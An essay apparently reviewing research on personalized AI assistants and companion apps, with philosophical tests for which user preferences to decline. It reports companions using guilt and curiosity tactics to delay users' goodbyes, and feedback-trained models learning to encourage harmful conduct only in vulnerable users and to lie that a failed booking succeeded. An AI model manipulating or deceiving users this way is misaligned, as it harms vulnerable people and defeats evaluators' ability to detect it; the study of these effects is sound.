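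Akbulut and colleagues tested personalization directly in their five-day trial and reached a similar result. One group used a model with their survey profile, another used a model with summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a control group used a model with no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session, found it more competent and useful, and reported more intimate conversations. None of these trends differed significantly between the groups. Personalization also made no significant difference to how creepy people found the model, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task.

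Repeated exposure is the natural explanation for the changes. But every group used an AI, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

Personalization did affect how willing people were to follow the model's advice. After the first session, people with either kind of personalized model were less willing than the control group. In the memory group, the model's memory can't have caused this, because it had nothing to remember on the first day. The cause was probably the instruction to personalize. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's and largely caught up.

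The memory group also gave away more as the days passed. The number of personal disclosures in their conversations grew by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the control group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. A model with memory may therefore get more material to remember without the user noticing. (This analysis and the one on advice were exploratory.)

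People in the trial's control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems recognizably machine-like, and so is less likely to replace a friend. If that guess is right, a profile can threaten human relationships less than a conversational memory does.

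Neither trial tested a system that learns from each person's reactions. Kirk and colleagues fixed the level of warmth for each participant in advance, and Akbulut and colleagues kept the same instructions throughout. Their null results are therefore weak evidence about a product that adjusts its warmth to whatever keeps Mara talking.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

The product of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI is a relationship with a character who acts as a friend, partner or confidant. People also look for relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through these general assistants. But companion apps show what can happen when a company earns money from the time people spend with a character.

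*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used one. Since the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, they were probably the characters' default behaviour and not a response to a particular user's weaknesses.

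To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. The companion replied in one of six ways, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishes the person a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
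| Begs the person to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the last tactic, and anger explained some of the extra messages with all five. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that counted messages would record "You can't stop me" as engagement, and if it learned from that count, it would adopt a preference the person had just denied having.

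The extra time was at most about a minute and a half. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, which limits how often the tactic can be used. It may not even benefit the app, since a later experiment found that such replies made people more inclined to abandon it and speak badly of it.

Long-term users could react differently. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that seems hurt appeals to the user's urge to look after others as well as to their own need for comfort. Leaving it then means abandoning someone who appears to need help. Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the goodbye experiment. This counts somewhat against the idea, but they had known the companion for only 15 minutes. In a survey De Freitas describes, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone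 in their lives except a close family member.

### Loneliness relieved and loneliness prolonged

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), co-written by De Freitas, reports that talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. Over a week of use, the relief came back each day but did not build up.

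Some people report much larger benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey can't show what would have happened without it, but even a few such cases would count heavily in an app's favour. De Freitas, again citing co-authored work, also describes a six-week trial in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing compared with students who did not get the app.

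The advantage shrinks when the comparison group has something else to do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting with Replika to playing word games. According to De Freitas's review, the 21-day trial had 183 participants and found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive.

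UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could well have affected the result, but the lack of memory seems less important because memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

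These trials involved modest use, so they can't settle what happens to people who spend hours a day with a companion. Studies of heavy users follow people who chose to use the apps, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intensive users of Character.AI tended to have higher wellbeing. But people who used it for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) singles out users with limited social networks. The 2025 paper found lower wellbeing among people with small networks, but no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed that link.

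*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, to use it for companionship and to confide in it. Continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person accounted for most of that link. The effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for the path from early use through continued use to later wellbeing.

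Zhang and colleagues interpret this as companions displacing human contact. But they measured current chatbot use, human contact and later wellbeing in the same survey, so it is also possible that people turned to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. The 63% who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

Loneliness and chatbot use may well feed each other, though the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is weaker. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people's social use of chatbots rose, their loneliness tended to rise later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted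 more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonely people turn to chatbots and more surprising that chatbots might make people lonelier.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that companions help isolated people but that heavy, dependent use can reverse the benefit, especially for people with little human support. This is plausible and would explain why companions look harmless in short trials but worrying in surveys of heavy users. However, no experiment has followed the same people from relief into dependence.

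### Training on the approval of vulnerable users

The goodbye tactics were the same for everyone, but training can also produce a model that treats vulnerable people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. In their main test, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom wanted to take drugs or steal. The training ran in a loop:

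1. The model reads a short background on the user along with the user's message, and replies.
2. Another language model, playing the user, decides how satisfied the user would be.
3. Training strengthens the best-rated replies and weakens the worst-rated ones.
4. The updated model talks to more users, and the process repeats.

In one version, 98% of the users rewarded sound advice and 2% rewarded encouragement. The 2% had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful conduct in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the backgrounds did not describe those users as gullible.

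This model learned to personalize because that was the only way to please both groups, even though nobody had given it a personal reward or told it to look for differences between users. Williams and colleagues expected the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, presumably because those tests rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to prevent the behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes had a side effect. In a travel-booking task, the unfiltered model learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, while the model trained on filtered data learned to talk the user out of the trip.

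No real people took part in these experiments, and real users might not reward such replies. But the argument depends only on a small minority doing so, and many people preferred flattering answers in the experiments on sycophancy.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the test in adapted settings with 11 models and equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. The training method strengthened only answers that a model already gave fairly often. When the prompt cast the model as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable, larger models did much less harm than small ones. When the model was a general assistant and had to infer vulnerability from a user's validation-seeking style, larger models did more harm. In one example, a 23-year-old who hopes to become a fashion model asks about smoking to stay thin, and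 the reply includes "you'd be a fool not to try".

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the general-assistant setting step by step to find the reason. Adding the therapist role was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models were clearly safer only after the researchers also stated that the user was vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models therefore seem better at heeding an explicit warning and at detecting who wants approval.

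The protection in the therapist setting came from safety training, because models of the same size without it did about as much harm as the smallest chat models. The users were again simulated, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading assistants. But they suggest that it matters in practice whether an assistant is told that a user is vulnerable or has to infer this from the user's style while it trains on their approval.

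### A gambler and a lonely user

A man asks his assistant for betting tips every Saturday. His usual style is brief, cocky and full of football slang, and it always ends with an accumulator, a single bet on several matches that pays only if every pick wins. The assistant can safely adopt the brevity and the slang, but not the cockiness, which implies that he is likely to win. It can use the same slang to tell him that if a bookmaker keeps 5% of the average stake on a single match, the expected loss on a five-match accumulator is about 23% of the stake, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77.

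Whether the assistant should give him tips depends on whether betting is a pastime or a harmful habit for him. It can't tell which from the log of Saturdays, because a man who enjoys risking £5 may send the same requests as one who has lost the rent. What he has told the assistant is better evidence. If he has said that he is trying to win back last week's losses, or that he promised his wife he would stop, the assistant should decline to pick bets. It can still discuss the matches and offer help with quitting.

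An assistant can usually decline a preference and still do the task, but here the request is itself part of the habit, so the assistant can't decline the preference without refusing the request. The bettor could fairly object that he is an adult, that betting is legal and that the assistant is judging him on a few remarks. That objection is strong if the only evidence is how often he bets, but weak if he has said he wants to stop. The assistant's memory helps him in this case, because without it the assistant would know only that a football fan had asked a question.

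A housebound widower asks for a companion that calls him darling and is pleased to hear from him every evening. The evidence supports giving him much of what he wants. The relief is real, if brief, and the four-week trial found no average harm to health from a warm model. Texting a fellow student worked better, but this man has nobody to text. A cold model also has drawbacks, since 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to Kirk and colleagues' coldest version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

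Attachment peaked at the moderate level of affection, so a moderate dose is not an obvious compromise. De Freitas more usefully proposes keeping the features that give steady comfort and removing those that make leaving painful. The assistant could then accommodate the user's wish for affection by speaking to him fondly, remembering his wife's name and letting him go at the first goodbye. Telling him that it had been lonely all day would go further, because the assistant would then be basing what it presents as true about itself on his wish.

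Suppose that, after some months, he starts ignoring his daughter's evening calls to avoid interrupting his conversation with the assistant. His sessions would get longer, and a system that rewarded engagement would score this as an improvement. The assistant should suggest that he answer the phone.

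## Tests for deciding which preferences to decline

The verdicts on the gambler, the widower and Mara relied on different standards. The gambler's own wish to stop counted against giving him tips. The widower's case depended on what the conversations did for him and his family, and Mara's view of antibiotics failed because it is false. Each of these standards is a possible test for which preferences an assistant should decline. Philosophers and economists worked on most of them long before chatbots existed, often when asking which preferences a government should count.

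### The case for adopting nearly everything

People who want few limits usually start from autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. Their argument goes like this:

1. *Adults may run their own lives as they see fit, even badly.* Most people accept this where nobody else gets hurt.
2. *An assistant that someone uses every day is part of how they run their life, like a diary.* But a diary contains only what its owner writes, while an assistant makes claims of its own.
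3. *So an assistant should follow its user's preferences, whatever its developer thinks of them.*

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) count autonomy among the benefits of personalization, because people who can shape an assistant may come to see it as their own. They add that this depends on proper protection for personal data. That condition matters in practice because ChatGPT saves most of its memories without a request from the user. Mara authorized the preference she typed in, but not one that software guessed from her thank-yous.

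The argument from autonomy is also limited because an assistant, unlike a diary, makes statements of its own. Autonomy gives a client the right to choose an ugly house, but it doesn't oblige the architect to say that an unsafe one will stand up. Similarly, Mara is free to ask her doctor for antibiotics, but the assistant doesn't have to agree with her.

A second argument is that averaging people's preferences together leaves many of them poorly served. Gârbacea imagines that 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model that follows the majority fails the 40%, and such mismatches add up across preferences. If people also split 60/40 on formality and on level of detail, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 0.6³ of people, or about 22%, are in the majority on all three. The other 78% get answers that are wrong for them in at least one way.

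The pool may not even represent the public. Kirk and colleagues report that about 20 workers supplied 80% of the human choices in one early training dataset and five contractors supplied half of another. So an assistant that ignores Mara's preferences still reflects other people's, probably those of strangers.

Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, but this argument is less convincing than the 60/40 example. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and she concedes that it doesn't apply directly to reward models. People also disagree about what it implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, William Riker took it as proof that populist democracy is impossible, while Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information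 for good collective choices. If Sen is right, the remedy could be to learn more about what people want, without giving each of them a separate model.

Gârbacea responds to the objection that today's assistants already satisfy most people by arguing that those people have never tried a better one. That is a fair point, but *PRISM-X* found only a marginal gain from training on each person's choices, so a better assistant may not satisfy them much more.

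The third argument is that "extreme" easily comes to mean "unpopular". In many societies of the early 1700s, the view that slavery is always wrong would have been far from the average opinion, so a filter based on that distance would have removed it. Today the same filter would remove the views of small religions and some good scientists along with those of cranks. This is a strong reason not to judge preferences by how far they are from other people's, but it still allows tests based on what a preference contains or does.

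Gârbacea accepts such limits herself. She would let assistants adapt freely in style, tone, length and level of expertise. For sensitive topics and vulnerable users, she would add safeguards, such as telling people what the system has inferred and letting them correct it. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm the same for everyone. She also worries about value lock-in, where an assistant satisfies people's present preferences so well that they never have a reason to revise them. Since autonomy includes being able to revise one's preferences, even a firm believer in autonomy has a reason not to have assistants adopt every preference.

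### Harm to others

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, measures how well someone's life is going by that person's own preferences, corrected for errors of fact. Theories of this kind have trouble with cruelty. If enough people each get a little pleasure from the persecution of one family, their combined pleasure could outweigh the family's suffering. Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, dealt with this in other work by giving no weight to antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Applied to an assistant, his reasoning becomes:

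1. *We give weight to other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them.* Some utilitarians would reply that satisfying a wish is good whatever its source, and that ignoring a bigot's wishes treats him as less than an equal.
2. *Goodwill towards everyone cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of malice.* This is hard to deny, but malice can be difficult to tell from ordinary partiality, such as wanting one's own child to win the prize.
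3. *An assistant that adopts a user's malice helps him act on it.* If he only wants company in his contempt and nobody else reads the conversation, it may hurt no one.
4. *So an assistant should decline malicious preferences.*

Harsanyi answers the charge of inequality by saying that a hostile person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", because only his hostile preferences are excluded. Similarly, an assistant can decline a bigot's hostile preferences and still give him recipes in the format he likes.

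Private contempt is a harder case. Kirk and colleagues would accept a rude or sarcastic assistant, but they warn that a racist or extremist one risks serious harm to other people and to society. That harm is a prediction, and the experiments on social media feeds found only weak evidence that congenial content makes views more extreme. A test based on proven consequences might therefore allow private contempt. Harsanyi's version would still exclude it, because it rules out malice regardless of the consequences.

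Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes output filters, which block certain results, from input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the decision altogether. A ban on hateful poems is an output filter. If a man who despises an ethnic minority asks where to buy a house, an assistant with his contempt in its profile could still steer him according to who lives where. Goodin observes that a perverse preference can influence the choice among the options an output filter allows. He also thinks that counting a degrading preference is disrespectful to its targets even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Both points favour keeping contempt out of the profile or the personal reward, as well as blocking hateful answers.

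Goodin wants to justify this without appealing to any values that the hostile person rejects. He argues that people could agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else did too. The house-hunter presumably doesn't want his neighbours' assistants to share their contempt for him. Goodin also argues, less convincingly, that humiliating someone is satisfying only if society recognizes the victim's dignity, so a sadist's own preferences imply that others should respect it. That may be true of some sadists, but many people seem to enjoy despising people they think have no dignity.

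### Truth

The second test applies to beliefs.

1. *A belief can be wrong in a way that a taste cannot.* Many opinions mix the two, as the prison abolitionist's politics do.
2. *A false belief tends to defeat the believer's own aims.* Some false beliefs seem to defeat nothing. A plumber can think the Earth is flat and still fix the sink.
3. *On some questions, the evidence is strong enough for an assistant to take a side.* But experts have sometimes agreed on a mistake, and a model can be confident and wrong.
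4. *So an assistant should not assert a false claim because its user believes it.*

Harsanyi has an example close to Mara's. Ron has pneumonia and wants medication B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B would do almost nothing for his type of pneumonia, but medication A would work. Harsanyi distinguishes Ron's actual preference, which is for B, from his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Ron's informed preference is for A, because he wants B only as a way to get well. An assistant that recommended B because Ron asked for it would not be helping him get what he wants.

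The case of the flat-Earth plumber needs a different argument. Harsanyi says that people do not want to live in "a fool's paradise" and that they want real success and real love, even if they could never tell these from a perfect illusion. Most people who deny a settled fact probably want the truth too, since they think they have seen through a deception. If the plumber said he didn't care whether the Earth was flat and just enjoyed the idea, he would be asking for fiction, which the assistant could write.

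This is a better basis for the test than Gârbacea's. She says accuracy must stay the same for everyone because it affects other people. That explains why the rule covers antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria, but not why it covers the shape of the Earth.

Experts can be wrong, which is a good reason to apply the test only to well-settled questions and to give the evidence along with the answer. But it is not a reason to agree with users, because Mara's belief in antibiotics doesn't make the experts less likely to be right.

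The truth test also does not apply to many preferences. Wanting to be very thin or disliking one's neighbours is not a factual error, although people often support such preferences with false claims.

### Reflective endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his paper give the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work." Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when you want a particular desire to be the one that moves you. An unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to, and she wants the second desire to move her. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire moves him. According to Pomona College's notes, Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict lacks free will because her will is not the one she wants to have. Mara is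 in a similar position, on a small scale, if she is still chatting at two in the morning and wishes she wanted to go to bed.

Ideal-adviser theories instead define what is good for someone as what a fully informed and clear-headed version of them would want for them as they are now. The phrase "as they are now" matters because a fully informed Mara would not need an explanation of why antibiotics fail against viruses, but she would want the actual Mara to get one.

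Both approaches support an argument of this form:

1. *A desire that someone wants to have represents them better than one they merely act on.* Yet a gay man raised to be ashamed of himself may wish he did not desire men, and it is hard to believe that this wish represents him better than the desire.
2. *Calm, informed thought corrects mistaken preferences.* It may not correct a preference that has shrunk to fit a person's circumstances.
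3. *An assistant can find out what its user would endorse.* Nobody can observe a reflection that never took place.
4. *So an assistant should adopt only the preferences that its user would endorse on reflection.*

An ideal-adviser theory works better than Frankfurt's in cases of shame, because accurate information about sexuality might remove the man's wish to be different. It works less well for adaptive preferences, which people form by giving up on what they think they cannot have. Suppose a woman whose employer has passed her over for twenty years tells her assistant that she has no interest in management jobs. She might say the same after a week of calm, well-informed thought. But it would be presumptuous to assume that she secretly wants promotion, because many people don't. The assistant could leave management out of its routine career suggestions but mention an opening that suits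 her unusually well.

A user's preferences can also adapt to the assistant's behavior. After a year of automatic praise, Mara might sincerely say that she has no use for criticism. This would be weak evidence that she would have chosen automatic praise at the start.

To find out what people would endorse, Harsanyi looks for evidence in what they say and do, since he admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. His example is Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided after much thought to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that he acts on it, and perhaps also in how it feels. But if he could choose which desire to satisfy, he would choose the desire to quit, and he shows that he means it by asking a doctor for help. A reward model trained on what Jack does would learn that he likes cigarettes.

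People's choices can be misleading even without such a conflict. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) discusses two answers to the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both politely asked what the user meant, and an annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter answer sounded dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Someone who saw only the choice would naturally guess that the annotator liked the extra detail. Asking people for their reasons is more reliable than guessing, but it takes more of their time.

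An assistant needs to check whether a user would endorse a preference on reflection only when adopting it could make the user lose something that matters. Most preferences don't carry that risk. Harsanyi describes a man who drinks coffee every morning without having compared it with all the alternatives. His preference is not fully informed, but he loses very little if he is wrong. The same is true of a user who likes bullet points.

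### The user's welfare and the paternalism objection

A simpler approach is to skip the question of what users would endorse and consider what is good for them.

1. *An assistant should serve its user's interests.* A user may reply that she wanted a tool and not a guardian.
2. *People sometimes want things that are bad for them.* How often this happens depends on what makes something good for a person.
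3. *An assistant can sometimes recognize these cases.* It knows only fragments of the user's life, and its developer may profit from one answer over another.
4. *So an assistant should decline preferences that would leave its user worse off.*

Harsanyi describes Tim Scanlon as holding that people want friendship and knowledge because these things are good for them. Harsanyi thinks such things are good for people because people want them, so friendship would have no value in itself for a solitary creature with no desire for company. This dispute matters when someone understands all the facts and still wants something harmful. Scanlon's view implies that it could still be bad for her, but if Harsanyi is right that it could not, the welfare test would add little to reflective endorsement. Harsanyi also thinks, however, that people can get their priorities wrong by their own standards, for example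 by making fitness the centre of their lives at the expense of activities they would value more on reflection.

The main objection to the welfare test is that it is paternalistic, overriding people's wishes for their own good. Heath (1988) makes a related complaint about Harsanyi's theory in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, arguing that excluding choices that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty. The danger to liberty is real, because whoever decides which choices are rash can apply that label to any choice they dislike.

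Elsewhere in his book, Goodin defends some paternalism by governments. He agrees that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he thinks they are less reliable when they lack the will to act on their decisions, have to weigh probabilities, or face consequences far in the future. He thinks public officials can judge better in such cases because they have no personal stake and voters can remove them.

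Even if Goodin is right about officials, his argument doesn't carry over well to AI companies. A company may earn more when users keep chatting, so it often has a stake in what it judges to be good for them. Users also can't vote its managers out, although they can leave. Both points count against trusting a company's view of its users' welfare, particularly when that view is also good for business.

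An assistant that declines a preference doesn't force anyone to do anything. If it won't praise every draft, a user who wants that praise can ask a friend or try another product. This makes its paternalism milder than a government ban, though the difference is smaller if a few companies supply most assistants and they all decline the same preferences.

Soft paternalism overrides a choice only if it is uninformed or not fully voluntary, such as a request for one more tip from the gambler who has promised to stop. Hard paternalism overrides free and informed choices as well. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, because the assistant can justify it by what the user wants. Hard paternalism seems justified, if at all, only where the harm is serious and difficult to undo. Reading nothing but bad detective novels does no such harm, so the assistant should keep recommending them to Mara if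 that is what she wants.

### Informed choice

Another way to avoid paternalism is to let users decide in advance, knowing the facts. Unlike reflective endorsement, this test depends on a decision the user has actually made.

1. *Adults may choose how an assistant treats them if they know what they are choosing.* This covers only effects on themselves, since no one can consent on behalf of the neighbours.
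2. *A clear explanation and a setting are enough to make the choice informed.* But flattery can pass for honesty, as it often did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.
3. *A choice stands until the user changes it.* People forget their settings, and their circumstances change.
4. *So an assistant should adopt whatever its user has knowingly chosen.*

This test spares the assistant from guessing at anyone's deeper wishes. Gârbacea would let users see, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned, and would give their own instructions priority. This control is limited because users can choose only among the options a developer offers. Ziems and colleagues point out that most users have little influence over how developers design these systems.

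People can also make informed choices that bind them later. At noon, Mara could tell her assistant to stop chatting at midnight. At ten past midnight, she may want to cancel the rule. There is good reason to keep to her noon decision, because she was calmer then and made it with this moment in mind. A developer could respect both decisions by having any change take effect the next day.

When a user knowingly chooses a preference, the choice can change what the assistant's words mean. If Mara switches on a mode called "encouragement only", she has less reason to take the praise as a verdict on her draft, so it is less likely to mislead her. But then the praise may not give her what she wanted. Harsanyi says that people want actual respect and not the illusion of it, and praise that Mara has requested may not reflect any respect for her work.

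### Bounds set by society

Under the tests so far, the user, the assistant or the developer decides. Another option is for society to set the limits.

1. *Personalized assistants affect people who never use them, so the public should have a say.* That is true of a racist assistant, but hardly of one that praises Mara's drafts.
2. *Laws and fair procedures can produce limits that people with different values can accept.* Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust.
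3. *Developers will apply these limits.* Kirk and colleagues assume good faith or regulation, and they concede that people with enough skill and computing power can build on openly released models without any limits.
4. *So an assistant should decline whatever falls outside the limits.*

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules:

| Tier | What it contains | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
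| One | Bans on material that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence | The company that provides the model must apply them |
| Two | Further bans, and requirements such as presenting several views on a contested issue | The model's provider, or the company that builds an application with it |
| Three | Individual preferences about answers | The user |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so if a company bans racist answers at Tier Two, no user can allow them at Tier Three. An assistant would mostly refuse a request that Tier One forbids, but it might respond to one that breaks a Tier Two limit with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support. Kirk and colleagues suggest that assistants could express different political views to suit their users, but only within liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism.

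The framework is clearer about who decides than about what they should decide. Beyond what is already illegal, Kirk and colleagues explicitly leave open which principles companies should use, so a company filling in Tier Two would still need something like the other five tests.

A different weakness of Tier One is that its contents depend on local law. In a country that bans criticism of the government, an assistant following Tier One might have to decline a dissident's politics. This is the same worry as "extreme" meaning "unpopular", except that here the law also punishes the view.

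Asking the public directly could help fill Tier Two. Bell and colleagues combine annotators' reasons for preferring particular answers with general statements from the public about the principles AI should follow. Language models turn this material into short principles, software groups similar ones, and language models then summarize each group. The general statements are necessary because serious dangers rarely come up in ordinary conversations, so a system that learned only from conversations would underemphasize those dangers. People in a survey preferred the resulting principles to a set inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use.

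Bell and colleagues group the public's general statements using a method designed to keep different sets of values represented. But their final selection favours principles near the centre of the whole collection, treating centrality as a rough sign of consensus. That step could exclude a sound but unusual principle, so even a careful consultation can end up favouring popular principles.

### Six cases under all six tests

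Suppose six people want different things from an assistant. A novelist wants blunt criticism. A Catholic wants moral questions answered from within Church doctrine. A plumber wants answers that treat the Earth as flat. A user named Mara wants constant praise. A young woman wants help with a diet that provides far less food than she needs. A house-hunter wants answers that share his contempt for an ethnic minority. In the table, "Allow" means a test gives no reason to decline.

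| Preference | Harm to others | Truth | Reflective endorsement | User's welfare | Informed choice | Society's bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt criticism | Allow | Allow | Allow | Usually allow | Allow | Allow |
| Answers within a religious doctrine | Usually allow | Allow if the assistant says whose view it is | Allow if he would keep his faith | Usually allow | Allow | Allow |
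| Denial of a settled fact | Allow | Decline | Decline if he wants to be right | Allow | Allow | Company decides |
| Constant praise | Allow | Decline where undeserved | Decline if she wants to improve | Decline | Allow if she knows it is automatic | Company decides |
| Extreme dieting | Allow | Decline only false health claims | Unclear | Decline | Unclear | Company decides |
| Hostility to an ethnic group | Decline | Decline only false claims | Allow if he stands by his hatred | Unclear | Allow | Decline |

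The tests point most consistently toward accepting the novelist's preference. Her wish for blunt criticism may be unusual, but it helps her write better and misleads nobody. The Catholic's preference is nearly as easy to accept, as long as the assistant attributes doctrine to the Church and gives the ordinary medical answer to a medical question. A doctrine that called for violence against outsiders would fail the harm test.

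No preference fails all six tests, and even ethnic hatred passes two of them, reflective endorsement and informed choice. Accurate information might change the house-hunter's mind if his contempt depends on false stories about crime, but he might also think it over calmly, with all the facts, and hate his neighbours just as much. Neither test is sufficient alone, because they show only whether a preference is truly someone's own, and a person's own preferences can be vicious.

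The tests differ most on the diet. It hurts nobody else directly, and wanting to be thin is not a factual error. The woman may know the risks and say she accepts them, so only the welfare test gives a clear reason to decline. It is harder to tell whether her choice is free. An eating disorder can distort how someone sees her own body, and if that has happened to her, declining would be soft paternalism. Goodin would also look at her other plans. He borrows the example of a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt, even though nearly everything else the driver wants depends on surviving the journey. If the woman hopes to finish her degree and run a marathon, her own aims count against the diet.

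A prisoner on hunger strike could be eating just as little, for reasons he has considered for years and still endorses. An assistant could help him write to the newspapers. The same sort of help for the young woman would be much harder to justify, even though the physical danger is similar.

Since no single test handles all six cases, an assistant needs an order of priority. Harm to others and truth should come first, because the user's consent cannot settle either. Where only the user stands to lose, informed choice is the best default, and what users have said about their own desires should count heavily. The welfare test should override a knowing choice only when the harm is serious and hard to undo. Society's bounds then serve mainly as a minimum and as a way to decide who settles contested cases. This order is a judgment. Someone who cares more about autonomy would leave the diet to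 the woman, and someone who trusts companies less would want the law to cover more of Tier Two.

In the four cases where adopting the preference is wrong, the assistant can still accommodate the user in some way. It can explain to the plumber why the ground looks flat from where he stands and why ships disappear hull first, or help him write a novel set on a flat Earth. It can give Mara an honest review in a friendly voice.

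The young woman is less likely to listen if the assistant lectures her. It can ask what she hopes will change when she is thinner and take her answer seriously. It can talk about meals without counting anything and encourage her to see a doctor. But it should not congratulate her on skipping lunch, even if she asks warmly.

The assistant cannot acceptably accommodate the house-hunter's contempt, but he may also have a worry that deserves an answer. If he is afraid of burglary, the assistant can give him the burglary figures for each street and suggest better locks, as bluntly as he likes, but it should leave out who lives there.

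## The rules developers and lawmakers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and together the documents cover most of the six cases. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains its aims at greater length and leaves more of their application to Claude. Both documents describe intended behavior, and both companies concede that their models don't always meet it. State lawmakers have mostly focused on companion chatbots, a narrower subject.

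### Who can switch off a rule

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore |
| Developer | OpenAI, or a company building on its models | No definitive medical, legal or financial advice |
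| User | Also the user, but only by saying so explicitly | No sycophancy |
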